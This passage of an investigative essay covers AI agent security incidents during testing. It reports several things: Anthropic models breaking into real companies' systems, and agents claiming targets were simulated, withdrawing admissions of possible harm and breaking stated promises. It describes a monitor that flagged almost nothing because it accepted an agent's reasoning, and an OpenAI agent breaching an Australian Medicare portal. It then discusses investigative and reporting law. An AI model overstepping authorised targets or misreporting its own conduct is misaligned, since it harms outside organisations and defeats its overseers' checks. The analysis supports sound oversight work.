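Reminders of the rules also worked, but their effect faded within a few steps. With no reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped at the points the researchers tested. When a message telling it to stay within its task was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90 percent of reruns. With one further step between the message and the decision, it stopped in 55 percent, and with three steps, in 40 percent. Anthropic suspects that starting on a course of action makes the model more likely to continue. Any text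 that follows the reminder might also weaken it. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's own hacking after the reminder with unrelated material.

Opus 4.7 reacted to different changes, as the share of reruns in which it continued to engage with the real company shows.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Made changes, tried to bypass logins or scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
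| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because it had already written that the company was real. Evidence that it had no permission mostly stopped it. It had apparently assumed that a company with the right name that it could reach must have agreed to take part, and in the reruns it questioned this only 1.5 percent of the time. That is negligent, but it is a different fault from Mythos 5's, and clear written limits should do more to correct it.

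The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was unusual. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns. It never backed off when they replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Inserting a neutral sentence in the same place raised the rate to 14 percent, so interrupting the model's reasoning may have some effect by itself. Investigators need this kind of control before they attribute a change in behavior to what the inserted text says.

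The researchers added an instruction telling the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Starting from the point where its target had disappeared, it quit within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times with a command that didn't work. A working way to quit might have prevented at least these two break-ins, and it would have been cheaper than retraining either model.

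### Questioning the agents

The researchers also stopped the transcripts at many points and asked the models what they were doing. The answers depended heavily on when they asked. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to about 88 percent of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. It rose again to about 40 percent after a later compaction of the older text. An investigator who questioned the model only when it published the package would have concluded that it was unaware it might be doing harm.

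Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

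The research model's promises were no more reliable. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

Some confessions were doubtful too. The research model always conceded at least some bias when the researchers asked about it, and Anthropic counts this in its favour. But in the example question that Anthropic published, the researchers told the model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away the rest, then asked whether that was biased. People also tend to agree with accusations put that way. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of its answers that it was authorised to attack the company. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it, it conceded every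 time that its actions were not permitted. This was a better question because the model had to look for a fact and could not find one.

Investigators therefore have to test a model's account of its motives, both against records and by experiment. They should ask open questions before pointed ones, put them to several copies at several points, and then change whatever the model gives as its reason to see whether its behavior changes. Opus 4.7 said it thought it had permission, and it mostly stopped when it saw that it had none, which supports its account. Mythos 5 said it thought it was in a simulation, but strong evidence against this barely affected what it did.

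An agent's untested account can mislead AI reviewers as well. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of the monitors that review its models' work afterward, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. With the research model, however, the monitor noticed the break-in only because the agent had written about the harm it had caused. Investigators should therefore have one reviewer read the transcript with the reasoning and another read it without. Anthropic's own search of 481 million transcripts also relied on an AI reviewer, Claude. It caught the Mythos 5 run despite the agent's reasoning, but it might have been fooled in a less conspicuous case.

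Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the tools showed signs that the model internally represented the system as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest.

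### How far the new explanation holds

The experiments are strong evidence that the models' stated beliefs do not fully explain what they did, but weaker evidence about what does. Some reruns started after the agent had already done something harmful, so a model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing a pattern. The researchers also used other models to classify most of the results and could not check all of them by hand. They are most confident in comparisons between altered and unaltered transcripts, because a badly calibrated classifier would distort both in much the same way. Anthropic says the researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

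The first explanation also still appears in the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September assessment but still concludes that the test environment had misled the model, "and the model believed it". Anthropic now claims less than that, although the false instruction did matter. In August the company acknowledged that its own set-up had contributed, by telling the agents they had no internet access and, in one case, by using a target that shared a name with a real website.

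Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the original instructions contributed to the four incidents. Anthropic could measure this by rerunning the exercises from the beginning in a sealed copy, with truthful instructions and a clear list of permitted targets, but its reruns started partway through. The closest evidence comes from Siren, a later test in which routine tasks tempted six Claude models to use resources outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8 percent of scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Stating the rules explicitly made the models less likely to try. This suggests that clearer instructions would have helped in the four incidents, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented them.

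Anthropic also built simulated exercises that the models could solve only by going beyond their permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least some of what it saw was fake. The models were correct, so the results don't measure how often they would do the same to a real company. The program running the exercises also tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised all three figures.

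The cause in training is even less certain. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company feared these exercises made the model lazy, so it released a version trained without them, which its employees had found much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a branch of the model trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a 10-point scale, where 10 is worst, compared with 4 for the released model.

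This is a plausible contributing cause, but the released model's training also included a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, which might discourage a model from asking whether a target is in bounds. Unless the branch had the same penalty, the comparison cannot separate the penalty's effect from that of the proposed cause.

Anthropic also suspects flawed training tasks that reward cheating. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks and tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. This kind of training can therefore cause such behavior, but it is unclear whether it did in Mythos 5, because biased reasoning did not become more common as that model's training went on. Anthropic has not identified a single root cause.

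### The British tests

A British case makes it harder to blame the false instruction alone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's hacking tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no hidden connection for it to discover.

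The Institute reportedly found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it examined. In one case, the agent reportedly used false identities to press the maintainer of a real piece of software for help. If the figures are right, someone who read ten transcripts at random would have had about a 40 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. The Institute's figures are also easier to interpret than the six runs that Anthropic's first search found among 141,006, because most of Anthropic's agents may never have had both an impossible task and an open connection.

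The Institute was investigating tests that it had designed and run. It does not sell the model, so it had less reason than Anthropic to play down the model's conduct, but it had reason to defend its own decision to allow internet access. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts itself, which would be a useful second opinion because each organisation has an interest in blaming the other.

### Irregular and its other customers

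Responsibility for the four incidents was divided between Anthropic, which wrote the instructions and supplied the models, and Irregular, which provided the environments. In July Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and said that neither had known about it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says internet access was "unintentionally made available". Neither description makes clear who was responsible for checking the connection.

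Anthropic said that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible, and it avoids an argument that could delay the work. But an investigation still has to establish who was supposed to do what, because otherwise each company can go on assuming that the other has checked. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts with Irregular, which also began its own inquiry. Two inquiries are better than one if each company writes down its own account of the configuration before they agree on a joint one.

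Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no open issues. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator was involved in its case, which concerned one of its Muse Spark models. Google later reportedly disclosed a breach in a test involving Irregular.

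Irregular is right that using an open connection is not an escape, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out. But whether the agents escaped has little bearing on how serious the results were. The failure also looks worse for the people who ran the tests, because they could have found an open connection by trying to visit a website.

When several companies use the same contractor, one error can affect all of them, and none may be able to see the pattern from its own records. While Opus 4.7 was inside the real company's system, it found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them, possibly during its own four runs or when another developer's model took the same exercise. Irregular is best placed to find out, because it knows which customers used which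 exercises. After a breach like this, a contractor should tell every customer whose tests had the same configuration, and customers should ask for this in their contracts.

Anthropic now asks outside testers of models without the usual safeguards to follow practices that assign some of these duties in advance. Before every evaluation, testers should confirm that the sandbox is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. They should also monitor runs as they happen and stop any that exceed their limits. They should tell the agent not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. This small change is a good one because the instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a false claim that there is no access gives the agent a reason to doubt that anything it reaches is real.

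### METR's inquiry

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted at OpenAI, which had set the dates.

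METR does not appear to have published the findings of its inquiry into the break-ins by late November 2026, but it published other work on Anthropic that autumn that is easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much more access. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that METR's November work is separate from the inquiry.

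For now, the revised explanation rests almost entirely on experiments that Anthropic designed, ran and graded itself. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of what the agent wrote, but they would need access to the model to check the reruns. In July Anthropic said it was discussing such access with METR for the models involved. METR could not rerun the main model at OpenAI because OpenAI had shut it down. With access to Anthropic's models, METR could repeat the experiments with its own transcript edits and graders, and restart the original exercises with truthful instructions.

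## The Medicare portal breach and what public investigators can compel

METR could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only on terms each company accepted, whereas a government can set the terms by passing a law. But when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, OpenAI was free to decide whether to tell anyone.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can download figures about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and on 6 October it apologised to a parliamentary committee. The committee received an explanation for the delay but apparently none of the records that would show what the agent did.

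### From the breach to the prime minister

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, puts the breach at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through its public interface, without an account or password.

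According to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

OpenAI found the run while searching billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Four weeks later, 84 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that OpenAI used AI to help write the email.

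The government then lost more time, as Services Australia did not look at the email until about 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and that evening it took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also handles cyber defence. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. The national audit office (ANAO) had earlier examined how Services Australia manages cyber incidents, and Services Australia had agreed to all 10 of its recommendations.

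Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, which was fair for the data involved but didn't account for what was unusual about the intruder. When a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had brought in the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, said it had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. OpenAI had made the same mistake in July, when it repaired Artifactory and restarted the agents.

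McDonald also told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so secrecy was no longer needed to keep other intruders out. He may have had other technical reasons for the request. But the victim of a breach can also have an interest in controlling the news, so an investigator should not rely on the victim's account alone.

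### What the hearing obtained

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before the joint select committee on AI. He said OpenAI had waited to contact anyone affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to share even partial information. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also attributed the delay to staff thinking of the breach as a technical matter and therefore looking for technical people to tell.

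These reasons are believable, but they don't account for all four weeks. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia about an open flaw on the first day and kept studying the agent.

Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face had noticed that someone was inside its servers, but in Australia only OpenAI, which was responsible for the incident, knew about it. No public investigator could have started work until OpenAI chose to write.

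OpenAI and Anthropic also told the committee that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored training runs as they happened and had told the state of New South Wales about a newer breach within 48 hours. OpenAI had published an apology a week before the hearing. The committee added the company's reasons and promises to the public record, and members can compare them with its conduct next time.

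Journalists and Parliament obtained some of the best evidence. ABC News got hold of OpenAI's notice, and a minister tabled the emails and text messages on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. The notice helps explain an apparent contradiction. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, he said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not support this, since it mentioned only aggregate statistics and file names. But OpenAI had told Services Australia about a test file in the notice two weeks earlier, so it had described the breach more fully in private than in public.

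Services Australia was also checking its own logs for anything the agent had done that the notice left out. Because those logs did not come from OpenAI, they would show how far to trust the notices that OpenAI has sent to more than 100 organisations around the world.

### What it could not obtain

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. A separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres also sent written requests to Altman and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents but have no practical way to enforce a summons against someone in California. Even within Australia, either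 house can fine a company at most A$25,000 for contempt under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987.

Altman's absence mattered for at least one question, because only he could say whether he knew of the breach before the government did. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary compiled partly by AI, reports that he met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, about a week before the government learned of it. OpenAI's security team had known for weeks.

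For most other questions, a more junior witness would have been better than either executive. The person who recorded the incident by 12 August could have explained who read the entry and who decided to wait. The agent's transcript would have shown whether it understood that it had no permission to use the system it was entering. Press reports of the hearing don't mention that person or the transcript.

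The committee was in the same position with Anthropic. Dave Orr, who runs the company's safeguards work, said it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". He was probably right, given how many transcripts Anthropic had searched. But the company's first search for break-ins had missed one, and the committee could not check the results of the second search.

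Police have stronger powers but did not use them. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry in a written answer that it had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. It is also unclear whether a crime occurred, since hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and there is no suggestion that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to break into the portal.

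### The review the government kept secret

Albanese also ordered a rapid review, which his own department ran with bodies including the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason, and that Marles said the report showed Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world.

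They may well be, but two of the agencies that handled the incident helped write that report, and nobody outside government can read it. The review asked for clearer rules on how agencies escalate an incident, after Services Australia took four days to tell the Signals Directorate, so it did not simply excuse the agencies. Publishing the timeline with the security details removed would have made the praise easier to believe.

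Australia had another option in the Cyber Incident Review Board, which the Cyber Security Act 2024 created to carry out no-fault reviews of serious incidents. The board has a limited power to demand documents from the companies involved. An attack can qualify for review if it used new methods or caused serious public concern. The board's review would have been more independent than one by the prime minister's department, but it might still have struggled to enforce a demand for records held in San Francisco.

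The recommendations are more ambitious than the review. One is for the government to consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported within a fixed time. Another is to protect people who report incidents and near misses. A third is for officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company if its model does harm that it took no reasonable steps to prevent. This would avoid the problem of intent, because prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions rather than the agent's state of mind.

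The government also plans to introduce legislation in 2027 for a regulator that can impose large penalties. The regulator's design will determine whether investigators in the next inquiry can see a transcript. Two American bodies offer different models.

### How air accident investigators get evidence

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation. Federal law lets its staff enter the site, examine wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas that a court can enforce. The manufacturer cannot restrict which dates or questions the investigation covers.

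The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's knowledge, much as the FBI needed the Army's anthrax scientists. It therefore makes the companies and unions involved "parties" to the investigation. They supply engineers, who help gather facts under the NTSB's direction. A party cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent it. It can propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause. An AI company could, as a party, explain how its logging works while the investigators chose which transcripts to read.

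Under this arrangement, a company can lose its status as a party to an investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had published details before investigators had checked them. Tesla said it had withdrawn. A company that loses party status can no longer take part in the investigation, but it still has to answer subpoenas.

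The law also separates finding causes from deciding who should pay by barring the NTSB's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for an engineer to admit a mistake, but the protection is far from complete because courts can still hear the underlying facts and other agencies can bring their own cases.

This model fits insiders and AI agents least well in how it handles deliberate acts. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that someone may have caused a crash by an intentional criminal act, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI. This works when the cause is obvious early on. With a suspected insider, investigators may not establish whether the act was deliberate until the end of the investigation. An agent's conduct can look deliberate even though no human intended it. An AI investigator would need to preserve evidence to a criminal standard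 from the first day, in case the agent turned out to have been working for an employee.

Even investigators with strong powers cannot obtain a record that nobody kept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Two months later, the NTSB still did not know who had done the work, because Boeing could find no record of it and the factory's cameras had recorded over the footage. Similarly, a power to demand transcripts would need to come with a duty to make and keep them.

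### The board that relied on cooperation

The United States set up a comparable body to review hacking incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, under an executive order of May 2021. Its members were officials and industry experts, and it could not issue subpoenas. Its most important report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), shows how much a board can achieve by asking for voluntary cooperation and the limits of that approach.

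Hackers whom the board linked to China had read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. They had forged access passes with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. The State Department detected the intrusion in logs it had paid extra for, and told Microsoft.

In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably ended up by mistake in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there. Microsoft later could not find any dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but did not correct the public explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board had no legal power to force the correction, but Microsoft knew the board was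 about to publish a report.

Neither the board nor Microsoft, which considered 46 hypotheses, found out how the hackers got the key. One hypothesis was that an insider had stolen it when Microsoft created it, seven years before anyone noticed the intrusion. Microsoft did not have logs that could confirm or rule this out, so a subpoena might not have revealed how the hackers got the key. But it would have let the board check for itself how carefully Microsoft had tested the insider hypothesis, which is the one a company may be least eager to confirm.

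In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was in the middle of investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power. Because Congress had not done so, a new administration could empty the board with a memo, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

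### What companies have to report

Neither kind of body can investigate an incident it has not heard about. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes that Australia already requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. But such a rule relies on the organisation under attack to report, and in the Medicare case that organisation had noticed nothing. Newer laws place a reporting duty on the developers of the most capable AI models.

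| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
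| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control that causes injury or death, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | No dedicated investigator; the attorney general can sue |
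| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents, defined in much the same way as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office oversees developers; the attorney general can sue |

The deadlines would probably not have applied to a breach like this one. The agent hurt nobody, disrupted nothing important and took no personal information, so if it had broken into the same kind of portal in Paris or Sacramento, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report it. If the deadlines had applied, counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, both before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 9 September, California time.

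These laws mostly define an incident by the harm it causes, a natural choice for a legislature that doesn't want a report about every odd test result. But this definition excludes the cases most useful to investigators, in which an agent crosses a boundary and happens to find only statistics. Australia's recommendation is better in this respect because it covers misaligned behaviour whether or not it causes harm.

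The deadlines are also weak because they start when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI learned of this one only because it had decided to search its old runs. A company that never searches has nothing to report, so a reporting law can discourage searching. Kwon said that OpenAI was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025. A law could require such a review whenever a company discovers one serious case.

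### A standing investigator for AI incidents

The strongest reason for a permanent public body is that it could compare incidents across companies, including companies that shared a contractor, as Irregular's customers did. It could also ask the questions that METR's agreement with OpenAI ruled out, such as why staff let a run continue.

Existing authorities could do some of this. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can order companies to hand over documents and answer questions, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. But the commission looks for unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that faces penalties has a strong reason to let its lawyers answer, and a case can end in a settlement without any explanation of why an agent acted as it did. Congressional hearings are public and quick, so they are poorly suited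 to the slow work of matching transcripts with server logs.

Companies would object that an investigator might leak secrets, including model weights and flaws that others could exploit. This risk is real and would grow if one office held sensitive records from every developer. Investigators can reduce it by reading transcripts on the company's premises, as METR did, and by copying only what they need as evidence. The need for secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold an investigation's conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board published a detailed report on an intrusion by a foreign intelligence operation, while Australia has published only recommendations about a breach that its prime minister called minor.

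Expertise may be the harder problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents, and asked where the plan provided for them. The work is also expensive, and no public body is likely to repeat a review as large as OpenAI's. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised chips. Over a year that would be more than $180 million, while Congress gave the whole NTSB about $140 million for 2024.

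The company can search its records at its own expense, and the investigator can check a random sample and then concentrate on a few incidents. For the Medicare breach, the essential evidence is one transcript, the server's logs and the messages OpenAI's staff exchanged between 12 August and 9 September. A small team could read it all. The party system would supply engineers who know the software, but the team would need enough expertise of its own to notice when they were wrong.

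Public investigations are also slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and it can issue urgent recommendations at any time. The most urgent task for a public body investigating an AI incident would be to stop evidence from disappearing. On the first day, it could order the company to preserve transcripts, saved versions of the model and staff messages, and then take longer to determine the causes.

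The objection I find most serious, a reader from an AI company might say, is that fear of investigation will make companies report less.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself and reported it, although no law required it to. A company that expects a criminal case might search less thoroughly or write less down. Australia's reviewers evidently took this risk seriously, since they compared the protections they wanted with the country's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident.

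Such protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. If OpenAI reports a breach promptly, a regulator should not be able to use that report to fine it, but an investigator should still be able to demand the transcript and ask who knew. Penalties would fall mainly on companies that hide an incident or destroy the records. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would accept a duty to report, but they have not been tested on a duty to hand over evidence.

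The location of the evidence also limits what any one country can do. The transcripts and most of the witnesses are in the United States, so an American investigator with the NTSB's powers could reach them most easily. Australia could make cooperation a condition of selling AI services there, which would give companies a stronger reason to answer than a summons they can ignore. This would work only for companies that value the Australian market more than their secrecy.

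## Why tolerating violations is dangerous, and when punishment backfires

Employees, like companies, can stay silent because they fear an investigation. In 2022 and early 2023, Jack Teixeira, a young airman at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. His colleagues had repeatedly noticed him looking at intelligence he had no reason to see. Some kept the details from security officials because they thought the officials might overreact.

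Teixeira maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing. He had a top secret clearance because the networks carried intelligence, but he didn't need to read any of it to do his job. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty to six counts of retaining and transmitting defence information, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### What his unit saw

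In September 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira taking notes from classified intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop. In October he asked such specific questions at a briefing that they ordered him to end his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 a sergeant saw him reading classified intelligence again. The supervisors recorded all three incidents in memos but left his access in place.

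The Air Force's Inspector General investigated Teixeira's unit separately from the criminal case. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* reports that people in the unit failed to take proper action once they knew what he was looking for, but that there was no evidence his supervisors knew about the leaks. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) lists the deliberate failure to report concerns among the main contributing factors. The Inspector General thought that if any of the people who knew most had reported it properly, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and ended the leaks several months earlier. Reporting could not have prevented the leaks altogether, because he had started before September.

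The unit had also made his behaviour look less odd than it was. Its leaders encouraged computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission. The Inspector General found that people confused having access to a classified system with needing to know what was on it. Guidance on reporting was inconsistent, and nobody supervised the night shift properly.

Starting in September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranking from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. It dismissed the wing's commander and permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended. Other units took over the intelligence group's mission.

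### What tolerance costs

People who want a response to every violation usually fear that otherwise violations will become normal, others will learn that nobody enforces the rules, the violator will gain access and skill, and investigators will lose early evidence. Some of these fears are much better supported than others.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way departures from a standard come to seem normal. The case behind it was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed. A presidential commission reported that managers had overridden engineers' warnings about the cold and had violated NASA's own rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes studying the three most controversial of these alleged violations and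 finding that the managers had followed NASA's rules in all three. She concluded that the accident was a mistake, not misconduct.

The mistake developed gradually. Engineers could inspect the seals only after a shuttle returned. When they found damage, they fixed what they thought had caused it, and the next shuttle returned safely too. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA therefore came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. But the safe returns were weak evidence that the risk was low. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and even if every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had about a 38 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely.

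Vaughan's study shows that a standard can slip while everyone follows the rules, so stricter enforcement would not have prevented the Challenger disaster. But it does support the narrower worry that people start to treat the absence of harm as proof of safety. The Google employees' practice of scanning badges for one another is a better example of a violation that had become normal.

There is less evidence that others learn from a tolerated violation. Nothing in the Air Force's summary suggests that Teixeira's colleagues began copying documents because he had got away with it. The clearest example is one of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which justified continuing partly by noting that its peers were doing the same. But those agents could read one another's messages, whereas employees often don't know how a manager dealt with a colleague. Research on crime generally finds that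 the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty, which is a reason to respond to violations consistently, but not necessarily harshly.

In these cases, violators gained access and skill. Hanssen kept his position after breaking into a colleague's computer and later used the FBI's database to follow the search for him. Teixeira seems to have become more careful. According to an FBI affidavit, a member of his chat group said Teixeira had at first typed out the contents of documents, then grew afraid that someone at work would catch him and began taking documents home to photograph. A few months earlier, his supervisors had told him to stop taking notes. By warning him but leaving his access in place, they may have taught him to hide what he was doing.

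The loss of early evidence is the best supported of the four. Government systems had logged Teixeira's searches for classified material, but investigators examined the logs only after the leak became public. If someone had read them in September 2022, the unit would have known how far his searches went. Hanssen's searches for his own name were also logged and went unread. When OpenAI's staff let agents continue in June 2026, they lost the chance to study the agents' conduct before it reached another company.

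All these examples come from inquiries into disasters, so they can't show how often a tolerated violation leads to one. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, including one spy, and 5 percent of the innocent ones, about 500 people, break a security rule each year. Even if the spy also breaks a rule, a violator picked at random has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being the spy.

Now suppose there are three independent kinds of violation, each with the same 5 percent rate. Only one or two innocent employees would commit all three, and someone who did would have about a 44 percent chance of being the spy. The real figure would be lower, because people who are careless in one way tend to be careless in others. Still, an organisation should record and ask about even a single violation, so that it can notice when violations accumulate and investigate.

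### How punishment silences witnesses

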